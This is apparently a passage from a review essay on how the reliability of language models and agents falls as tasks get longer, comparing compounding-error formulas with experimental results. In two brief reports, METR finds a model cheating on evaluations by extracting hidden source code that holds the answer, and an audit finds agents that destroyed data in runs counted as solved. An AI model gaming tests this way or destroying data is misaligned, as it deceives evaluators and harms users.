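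A second remedy was to tell the model at every turn to check its previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. Gemma 3 improved in the early turns, but the checks made its replies much longer, so it ran out of context sooner and then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

The third was majority voting, in which Gemma 3 12B gave several answers at each turn and the most common one was used. Together, the answers took about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have. Voting improved performance only marginally, and much less than reasoning did.

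### Faster than geometric decay

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on three tasks, each with one right answer. In the simplest, the model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. In the second it adds two long numbers, and in the third it multiplies strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, position by position, while keeping track of one overall factor called the phase. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, though not all of them did every task. None could run code, and an answer counted as correct only if every character was right.

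The data ruled out geometric decay for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped much faster than a geometric curve. Hou and colleagues fit it with

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1)),

where N is the length of the string, β₀ is roughly the error rate on a single step, and α says how much the rate grows with each added position. With α = 1 the decay is geometric. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which sounds negligible but isn't. For an illustrative β₀ of 0.1%:

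| Length N | α = 1 | α = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 88% |
| 100 | 90% | 49% |
| 200 | 82% | 0.003% |

Three other curves with the same general shape fit about as well, and one of them fit better in 14 of the 19 cases, so the fit is little evidence for the exact formula. The length at which accuracy falls to 50% is more reliable because it hardly depends on the choice of curve. It ranged from 7 to 344 positions, a tiny fraction of what the models can read, so a full context window can't explain the drop in accuracy.

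Hou and colleagues infer that errors at earlier positions affect later ones, but the data don't require this. Clustered errors alone would make the curve shallower than geometric decay. The steeper drop requires an error rate that rises with length, which could happen even if every position were independent. The model sees the whole string before it starts, so a longer string may make even the first position harder.

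The remedy, splitting a string into two parts with a separate prompt for each, is consistent with either interpretation. It wouldn't help if the error rate were constant, because the two parts' chances of success would multiply back to the original chance. On the multiplication task, splitting in two raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% point from about 80 positions to 136, and splitting in three raised it to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nothing when the phase had to be right, because it made too many mistakes recombining the parts.

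### Which part of the work fails

A step can be harder late in a run than early on, even if it looks the same. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with thinking switched off. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code in capitals, added two numbers and copied a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part separately in 20 runs.

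The model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, and it made copying and adding errors about 0.4% of the time throughout. Only its detection of duplicates got clearly worse, with the hazard rate rising from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The step had become harder because the model had more to remember. When a code had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early on. The extra errors were missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which can only come up late, and false alarms, where the model claimed to have seen a new code before. False alarms rose from one in the first half to 39 in the second.

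Serval also counted only the steps before a run's first mistake of any kind. The error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. With so few errors this is weak evidence, but it supports the point that mistakes can become more frequent even when there are no earlier ones to cause them.

The count, which had been perfect, was wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. Adding a list of the codes seen so far also made the count wrong in every run, although it reduced the errors on duplicates.

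Serval then tested recovery directly. Around step 100, in runs with no irrelevant text, he made the count in the model's last reply ten too high. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number, and none had returned to the true count 20 steps later. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The next table covers the harder case, where irrelevant text arrived before every record for 200 steps.

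| Added to each message | Runs with a wrong count | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (earlier runs) | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral filler | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant text, and the true count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| Irrelevant text and the true count every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |

A single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count, and four returned for at least five steps and then went wrong again. For this model and this kind of mistake, the probability of recovery was close to zero without external feedback and close to one with an outside source of the truth. The experimenter supplied the exact count, and Serval notes that a working system would need to get it from somewhere. His model is also small and was not allowed to reason, and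 Sinha and colleagues found that models follow their own errors when they answer without reasoning.

*Staying on Task* (2026) describes a similar split in longer tasks. When models sorted long lists of identifiers, their output stayed in a consistent order even after it stopped matching the list they had read. Across all the study's tasks and models, accuracy fell by an average of 62.8% as the context grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000.

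### Conversations and agent tasks

Users often give a request in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of task when a simulated user gave the full instructions at once and when the user gave them over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn conversations. Models tended to answer before they had all the information, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then kept building on those answers even when later turns contradicted them. Most of the drop came from lower reliability, meaning that the same model might do well in one conversation and badly in another on the same task.

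Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this diagnosis. They argue that the models have the ability to do the task but lose performance because they misunderstand what the user means. A method they designed to reduce these misunderstandings recovered much of the lost performance. Both accounts can be partly right. An early wrong guess is excusable when the model lacks a fact, but by the last turn the model has the whole request. If it still keeps that guess, it has failed to correct a mistake it could have corrected.

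An agent's task is harder to lengthen than a sum, because one can't simply repeat an action. Wang, Bai and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark for this purpose in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). They measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, which is eight for buying headphones under a price limit. A simple task therefore doesn't count as long just because an agent keeps failing and takes 50 actions. The researchers lengthen tasks by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as an extra permission check, or by joining separate tasks into one.

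The study covered more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held steady or declined gradually over the first extensions of a task, then dropped abruptly. The drop came very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases. With simulated robots, success was low after almost any extension.

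Some drop is inevitable even if the added steps don't interact. But geometric decay is steepest at the start, whereas Hou and colleagues found a plateau followed by a drop with strings of letters. These agents could also see the results of their actions and try again, so the scoring allows for repair, unlike in the running-total task. The tasks are more realistic, but their difficulty per step is no longer fixed. Joining two robot tasks, for example, means checking that the second hasn't disturbed the first, and this extra work could cause a sharper drop.

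### A million steps without an error

If a long history makes models worse, a system could give each step to a model with no history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They cite earlier tests in which leading reasoning models almost always failed beyond five or six disks when asked for the whole solution.

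The system made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, for each move. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the position of the disks and the last move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. The error rate per move did not grow noticeably with the number of disks, unlike in the experiments where models read their own histories.

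The rate was still around one in a thousand, which would leave about a thousand errors in a million moves. So they put every move to a vote. The system asks the same question again and again until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the rest, and all the wrong votes agree on one alternative. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. This holds for every sequence, so these are the odds of a correct decision, and

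P(wrong decision) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

The chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without a wrong decision follows directly.

| Lead required | p = 90% | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (no real vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| k = 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 35% |
| k = 3 | practically 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| k = 4 | practically 0 | 98.9% | practically 100% |
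| k = 8 | 97.6% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Each additional vote in the required lead, k, multiplies the odds that the winning answer is correct by p/(1 − p), which is about 1,000 for p = 99.9%. A task a thousand times longer therefore needs a lead only about one vote larger. The lead has to grow like ln s, where s is the number of steps, and the total cost grows like s ln s. Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3, and the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

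Small steps are essential to keeping the cost down. Two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and long answers seldom do. At p = 99%, asking for 100 moves per call instead of one multiplies the cost of the whole task by about 2.7, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

Voting also needs the errors to be independent, and they weren't entirely independent. Some positions confused the model for no apparent reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so the system discarded any reply that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, and errors like that can win a vote.

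The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. He replaced each component with a bundle of copies and used majority votes among the copies to correct errors. If the parts fail independently and rarely enough, adding copies can make the machine as reliable as desired. Von Neumann also allowed for failures in the parts that take the vote, while in Meyerson and colleagues' system an ordinary computer program counts the votes and, for practical purposes, never miscounts.

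These results are consistent with (1 − e)^n. The table uses that formula, with e as the chance of a wrong decision, because the system cannot repair a wrong move once it has accepted it. The million-move run counts against LeCun's further claim that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign. An ordinary autoregressive model made every choice, and e fell to about one in a billion at roughly three times the price.

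Since the vote happens before the move, it can also protect steps that can't be undone. For the agent that picks the wrong recipient one time in a thousand when it sends a message, requiring three matching choices would cut the rate to about one in a billion if the mistakes were independent. They wouldn't be independent if the address book were wrong, because every vote would then be wrong too.

The same condition may explain why voting barely helped Gemma 3 with its running total. All the voters read the same history, including its mistakes, so they probably tended to go wrong together. Voting also favors the most common answer, so it does harm if the model is usually wrong.

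Many tasks lack the puzzle's other advantages. A call needs no history beyond the position of the disks, but a programmer's next edit may depend on a decision from days ago. Good paragraphs and bug fixes are hardly ever identical, as correct moves in the puzzle are. Where a program can check an answer, as a test suite can for some code, the system can skip the vote and try again until an answer passes. The researchers also supplied the strategy. They distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and have only preliminary results, on multiplying large numbers, for a system that breaks up a problem by itself.

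The tasks in these experiments are artificial. A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, and a calculator can keep a running total. The Towers of Hanoi experiment also required a million moves with zero errors, so a single mistake meant failure, even though a player can always undo a wrong move by moving the disk back. An agent working on a real codebase has harder steps and no agreed plan, but it gets error messages and can usually undo what it has done.

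## Success rates across tasks of different length

The experiments with running totals and puzzles keep every step the same, but few people need an agent for such work. To study more realistic work, researchers mostly measure how an agent's success rate varies across tasks of different lengths. The best-known figures are the time horizons that the non-profit METR publishes for leading AI models.

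### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which an AI agent succeeds on half of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

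According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent attempts every task six times, and METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

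Most of the human times are averages over successful attempts by contractors with about five years of relevant experience. The contractors start each task without background knowledge of the project, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a string of separate jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. By the same rule, the million-move Towers of Hanoi run was hardly a long task. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

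### The latest values

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks difficult enough to measure newer models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A month later, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs with cheating. In September, METR (2026) instead tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition in training a small language model.

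Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, states that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, adds that the models did worse where success depends on judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

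The horizons may also overstate what agents can do outside a benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but much of the dispute about compounding concerns this unmeasured range.

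### An agent with a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. It has one adjustable number where METR's curve has two, and Ord judged by eye that it fit the data about as well.

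The model predicts an 80% success rate on tasks ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Under this model, the hazard halves each time the horizon doubles, so developers have in effect been halving LeCun's e every few months. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the hazard falls about tenfold in a year.

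Ord also thought a constant hazard suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow, because the three-state chain has an almost constant hazard even when it repairs 99 out of 100 mistakes.

People in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant half-life would predict. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the human data pools people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

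### Does the hazard fall?

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard is constant by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts, and the shape κ sets how the hazard changes with task length. The hazard is constant when κ = 1, rises when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. A puzzle about cancer inspired Hamilton. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large, long-lived animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. He wanted to know whether larger models had similarly improved at correcting errors.

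Every model had a Weibull shape parameter below 1. The best models fell between 0.6 and 0.9, while people were at about 0.37. Larger models had much lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value. Hamilton took the gap between models and people as a sign that people correct errors better, if the Weibull curve is the right one.

The table shows what the shape would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

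| Shape κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 39 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 6 minutes | less than 0.1 seconds | 31% |

A lower shape parameter means better results on long tasks and worse results on short ones. The human figure in the third column can't be right, because nobody fails 1% of tasks that take a tenth of a second. Curves fitted to tasks lasting minutes or hours can be badly wrong outside that range. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit equally well, and each is the better fit for seven models, but they give very different predictions for high success rates.

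Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. He put it at about 0.6 for most of them. He also noted that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate why Ord changed his mind and how much the figures depend on the curve fit. On METR's older set of tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.09 instead of 0.32. A Weibull curve through both points has a shape of 0.48, which is closer to the human value than most models' shapes are. But Hamilton's fit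 to all of the data gave Opus 4.5 much the same shape as other models, which left Ord "pretty puzzled". A later analysis of METR's records by Ruiqi Zhao put the model's 50% horizon on the older tasks at only 132 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 33 minutes. The two analyses nearly agree on the 80% horizon, so most of the unusually low ratio comes from METR's 50% horizon, which is more than twice Zhao's.

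### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1% per minute, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2% per minute. The last column gives the hazard one would infer from the average curve alone.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent hazard per minute |
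|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 82% | 90% | 0.96% |
| 60 minutes | 94% | 30% | 62% | 0.56% |
| 240 minutes | 79% | 0.8% | 40% | 0.12% |

The apparent hazard falls by a factor of eight because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Ord described this effect in a 2025 footnote but didn't return to it when he withdrew his hypothesis.

METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ a great deal in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, six independent runs would all have had the same outcome only 3% of the time. So most of GPT-5's failures at this length probably came from tasks it could not do, rather than from a small chance of disaster at every step. Neither retrying such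 tasks nor voting among several attempts helps.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a November preprint, shows that any curve of METR's form with β of at most 1 can be written as an average of constant-hazard curves. More generally, if the hazard within every task has the same Weibull shape k, and k is at least β, some spread of task difficulties reproduces METR's curve exactly. A curve with β = 0.8 could therefore come from hazards that fall slightly within each task, stay constant, or rise steeply.

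This applies when β is at most 1, which happens exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. They rule out a single constant hazard shared by all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant hazard. The same is true of Hamilton's shape parameters below 1, so they can't show that agents recover from mistakes, or that people recover better.

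### What repeated runs can add

An agent's record on the same task over several runs contains information that the curve lacks. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of human length t with probability

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k),

where Z is the difficulty of that particular task and s sets the time scale. Two independent runs both succeed with probability

p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k).

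The probability of succeeding twice on a task therefore equals the probability of succeeding once on a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long and has the same Z. Because this factor doesn't depend on Z, it also holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks. The factor is 2 if the hazard is constant (k = 1), more than 2 if the hazard falls during a task, and less than 2 if it rises.

Zhao estimated the factor from METR's public records of individual runs. The older release has 170 tasks and the newer one has 228. The factor was not reliably above 2 for any model, so there was no sign of a falling hazard. It was reliably below 2 for the five strongest models in the older release, including GPT-5, whose factor was about 1.2. The table shows how many of the strongest models have a 95% interval that indicates a rising hazard.

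| Data | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Runs that METR launched together may fail for a shared reason, such as a broken server, which would make the hazard seem to rise. Comparing runs from different batches removes that problem. The last row leaves out tasks whose human time is only an estimate, and without them the evidence from the newer release disappears.

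The results also depend on assumptions that the data can't verify. Runs of the same task have to be independent, and the spread of difficulties has to be the same for long tasks as for short ones. In both releases, the conclusion that the hazard rises also relies on METR's form for the overall curve. (Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code. Anyone can check the formula for p² by hand, but the estimates rest on the code.)

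A factor below 2 can arise even if errors don't compound. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, two successes would be no harder than one. The factor would be 1, and the model would give an infinitely steep hazard, even though the agent just couldn't do some of the tasks. GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours partly fit this pattern. Zhao accepts that k describes a hazard within a task only if a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. Otherwise, a high k may mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeated runs of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

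### A benchmark that reports faster decay

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, built a benchmark specifically to measure how reliability changes with length. It has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, spread evenly over four ranges of estimated human time. Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two set-ups, for a total of 23,392 runs. The average success rates in the basic set-up were:

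| Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 120 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as about four times as long as the shortest ones, so under a geometric decline, a model with success rate p on the shortest tasks would have a rate of p⁴ on the longer ones. For Qwen3 30B, that would be 33%, but its actual rate was 22%.

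The reported averages suggest the opposite. Geometric decay from 76.3% would give 0.763⁴, or about 34%, but the observed average was 50.5%. This comparison is a little unfair because mixing also makes the average of the fourth powers higher than the fourth power of the average. A fairer test uses each model's own rate.

| Model | Short tasks | Geometric prediction for 30–120 minutes | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
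| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Average | 76.3% | 46% | 50.5% |

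Eight of the ten models did better than the prediction. The paper's other example is Mistral Nemo, which did worse than predicted on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes but better on the longer tasks in the table. Most of the gaps between predicted and actual success rates are within the margin of error, because raising a success rate to the fourth power increases that margin to as much as 16 points. Only Mistral 24B's gap is clearly larger than that, and it goes against the claim.

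The fourth power is also a guess. In human time, tasks of 30 to 120 minutes are at least six times as long as tasks of up to five minutes, and a higher power would make the observed decay look even slower than geometric. In agent steps, the ratio could be much smaller. Khanal and colleagues report that document tasks which take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people just as long. Their partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks, so no single curve of success against human time describes both.

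They attribute the supposed excess to errors that cause more errors. As evidence, they report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. But a run that fails at the first subtask has had little time for errors to accumulate, so the longer tasks seem to have been harder from the beginning. That is also the alternative explanation for Zhao's rising hazards.

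Their measure of "meltdown", when an agent stops behaving coherently, has a similar problem. It flags a run when the variety of tools in a window of five calls passes a threshold, which requires at least four different tools, so an agent that repeats the same call forever would never trigger it. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models, had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks, at 19% and 13%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to ambitious strategies that spiral out of control, but an agent that competently uses many tools could also trigger the measure.

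The paper recommends splitting long tasks into short segments and restarting the agent for each one. It estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, but the higher figure is the success rate for a single segment. If a task needs four segments and all of them have to succeed, the success rate is about 74%, lower than the 79.8% without splitting. Splitting helps when something checks each segment and reruns the failures, or when shorter inputs make each step more reliable, as they did for some models in Hou and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark's second set-up, which let agents keep notes, lowered the partial-credit scores of six models on tasks over 30 minutes and left the other four about the same.

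### How small e would have to be

The benchmark's settings give a rough idea of the error rate that LeCun's formula would require. An agent could take at most 70 steps and write at most 2,048 tokens per step, so no run could exceed 143,360 tokens. For a 50% chance of success over n tokens, the formula needs

e = ln 2 / n,

which at this length is about one in 207,000. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 51.5% of the longest tasks. Most runs were probably much shorter, partly because of a separate limit on input, and at a tenth of the length e would be about one in 21,000.

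These figures estimate only the rate of errors that an agent never repaired. Visible mistakes can be far more common. Serval's small model, for example, made copying and adding errors about 0.4% of the time. Counting the mistakes an agent repaired requires a record of its individual steps.

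## Step-by-step records of agents' mistakes

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) compiled a record of this kind for 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 are computer use (tasks in a computer terminal, from the Terminal-Bench benchmark), 565 are software engineering (fixing reported problems in real software, from SWE-bench) and 102 are science (analysing biological data, from BixBench). The computer-use and software runs average about 30 steps, with a maximum of 200, and come from 2025 models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

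### Marking the first mistake

Two annotators independently read every run and marked its first mistake, if they found one. A third settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs that remained in dispute. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. The software and computer-use runs also have every step labeled correct or incorrect. These runs come from two earlier collections, one of them *TRAIL* (2025), and the researchers checked the labels against those collections. The science runs have only the first mistake marked.

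A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes something, which excludes reading a file. It must be wrong given what the agent knew at the time, not just in hindsight. And it must send the task "away from any path that could still solve it". Taken literally, the last condition makes recovery from a mistake impossible. But Rahman and colleagues also write that a run can succeed despite a mistake if a later step offsets it, so the annotators presumably looked for steps in the wrong direction. The definition that the measurements depend on therefore has the same ambiguity as LeCun's e.

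They count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite its first mistake. They judge by the outcome because an agent can return to sensible steps and still fail the task. The measure doesn't count damage done along the way, and in their safety audit they found solved runs in which the agent had destroyed data.

### How many runs recover

The annotators marked a mistake in 1,126 runs, and agents solved the task in 343 of these, a recovery rate of 30.5%. The rate varies greatly between domains. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts and percentages and doesn't appear in the paper itself.

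| Domain | Runs with a marked mistake | Solved despite the mistake | Solved when no mistake was marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 259 of 565 | 72% | about 76% |
| Computer use | 829 of 1,851 | 19% | about 51% |
| Science | 38 of 102 | about 5% | about 78% |

The overall figure of 30.5% mostly reflects the choice of runs, since about three quarters of the runs with a mistake come from Terminal-Bench. With equal numbers from software engineering and computer use, the figure would have been about 45%.

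In software engineering, runs with a marked mistake succeeded almost as often as runs without one. Either the agents repaired nearly all of their mistakes, or many of the marked steps did little harm. The gap in computer use is much larger, but the mistakes may not explain all of it, because a hard task makes an agent more likely both to make mistakes and to fail for other reasons.

In another 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, nobody could identify a decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe failure in these runs as building up gradually, but the step labels don't show this. The counts imply that in software engineering and computer use, these runs have no steps labelled incorrect. This may be because the definition of a mistake doesn't cover decisions that were reasonable at the time but turned out badly, or actions the agent should have taken but didn't.

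Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery, on noticing mistakes and on the contrast between domains "directional", and claim less certainty for them than for the rest of the paper. Their September 2026 preprint is unfinished, with bracketed notes where some of the recovery results should be. TRAVERSE, the benchmark they built from the record, has 600 software runs, although they say they selected it from a corpus with only 565 such runs.

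### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

To find out whether agents recognized their mistakes, the researchers had language models read the agent's reasoning after its first mistake in each run. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. When it did, it was usually reacting to an error message. Agents noticed the mistake without such a cue in about one run in seven.

One would expect the agents that noticed to recover more often. They didn't.

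| | Recovered after noticing | Recovered without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 76% | 76% |
| Computer use | 18% | 16% |

Two groups at 76% can't average 72%, the rate in the main text, so the comparison may leave out some runs, such as those of OpenHands, an agent program that doesn't show its reasoning. When the domains are pooled, agents that notice their mistakes even seem to recover less often, because they mostly notice them in computer use, where agents rarely recover whether or not they notice.

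*BenchTrace* (2026), a test of whether agents learn from their failures, has a similar result. Agents had to detect a failure, find the step responsible, and diagnose what had gone wrong. Detecting the failure made no difference to whether they avoided it afterwards. Agents that found the right step but misdiagnosed it avoided the failure less often than the others. Only agents that got all three parts right showed a clear improvement. For example, an agent can know which edit broke a build and still spend the rest of the run acting on a wrong explanation.

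In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, about 60% of the agents noticed that something was wrong, but this made almost no difference to the outcome. That fits poorly with the paper's discussion, which attributes long-run failure to "irreversibility and self-blindness", meaning that agents can't see their errors and so can't recover from them.

### Step labels in the two-state chain

The step labels give the first measured values for the two-state chain. The error probability a, the chance that a step is wrong after a correct one, is 3.0% in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the next is also wrong 40.4% of the time in software engineering and 58.1% in computer use, so the recovery probability b is 59.6% and 41.9%, respectively.

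| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability a | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Recovery probability b | 59.6% | 41.9% |
| Wrong steps in the long run, a/(a + b) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Wrong steps in the data | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average length of a wrong spell, 1/b | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| 30-step runs with no wrong step, (1 − a)^30 | 40% | 20% |
| Runs with no wrong step in the data | 54% | 55% |

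The chain gets the share of wrong steps nearly right, but any record with these transition rates must have about this share, whether or not the agents behave like a two-state chain. This is because, except at the ends of runs, every spell of wrong steps begins with one change from correct to wrong and ends with one change back.

The chain fails the real test, which is in the last two rows, and fails it badly in computer use. More than half of the runs contain no wrong step, but the chain predicts one in five. Accounting for differences in run length would raise the prediction, but probably not by enough to close the gap. The wrong steps are concentrated in fewer runs than they would be if every run had the same a and b.

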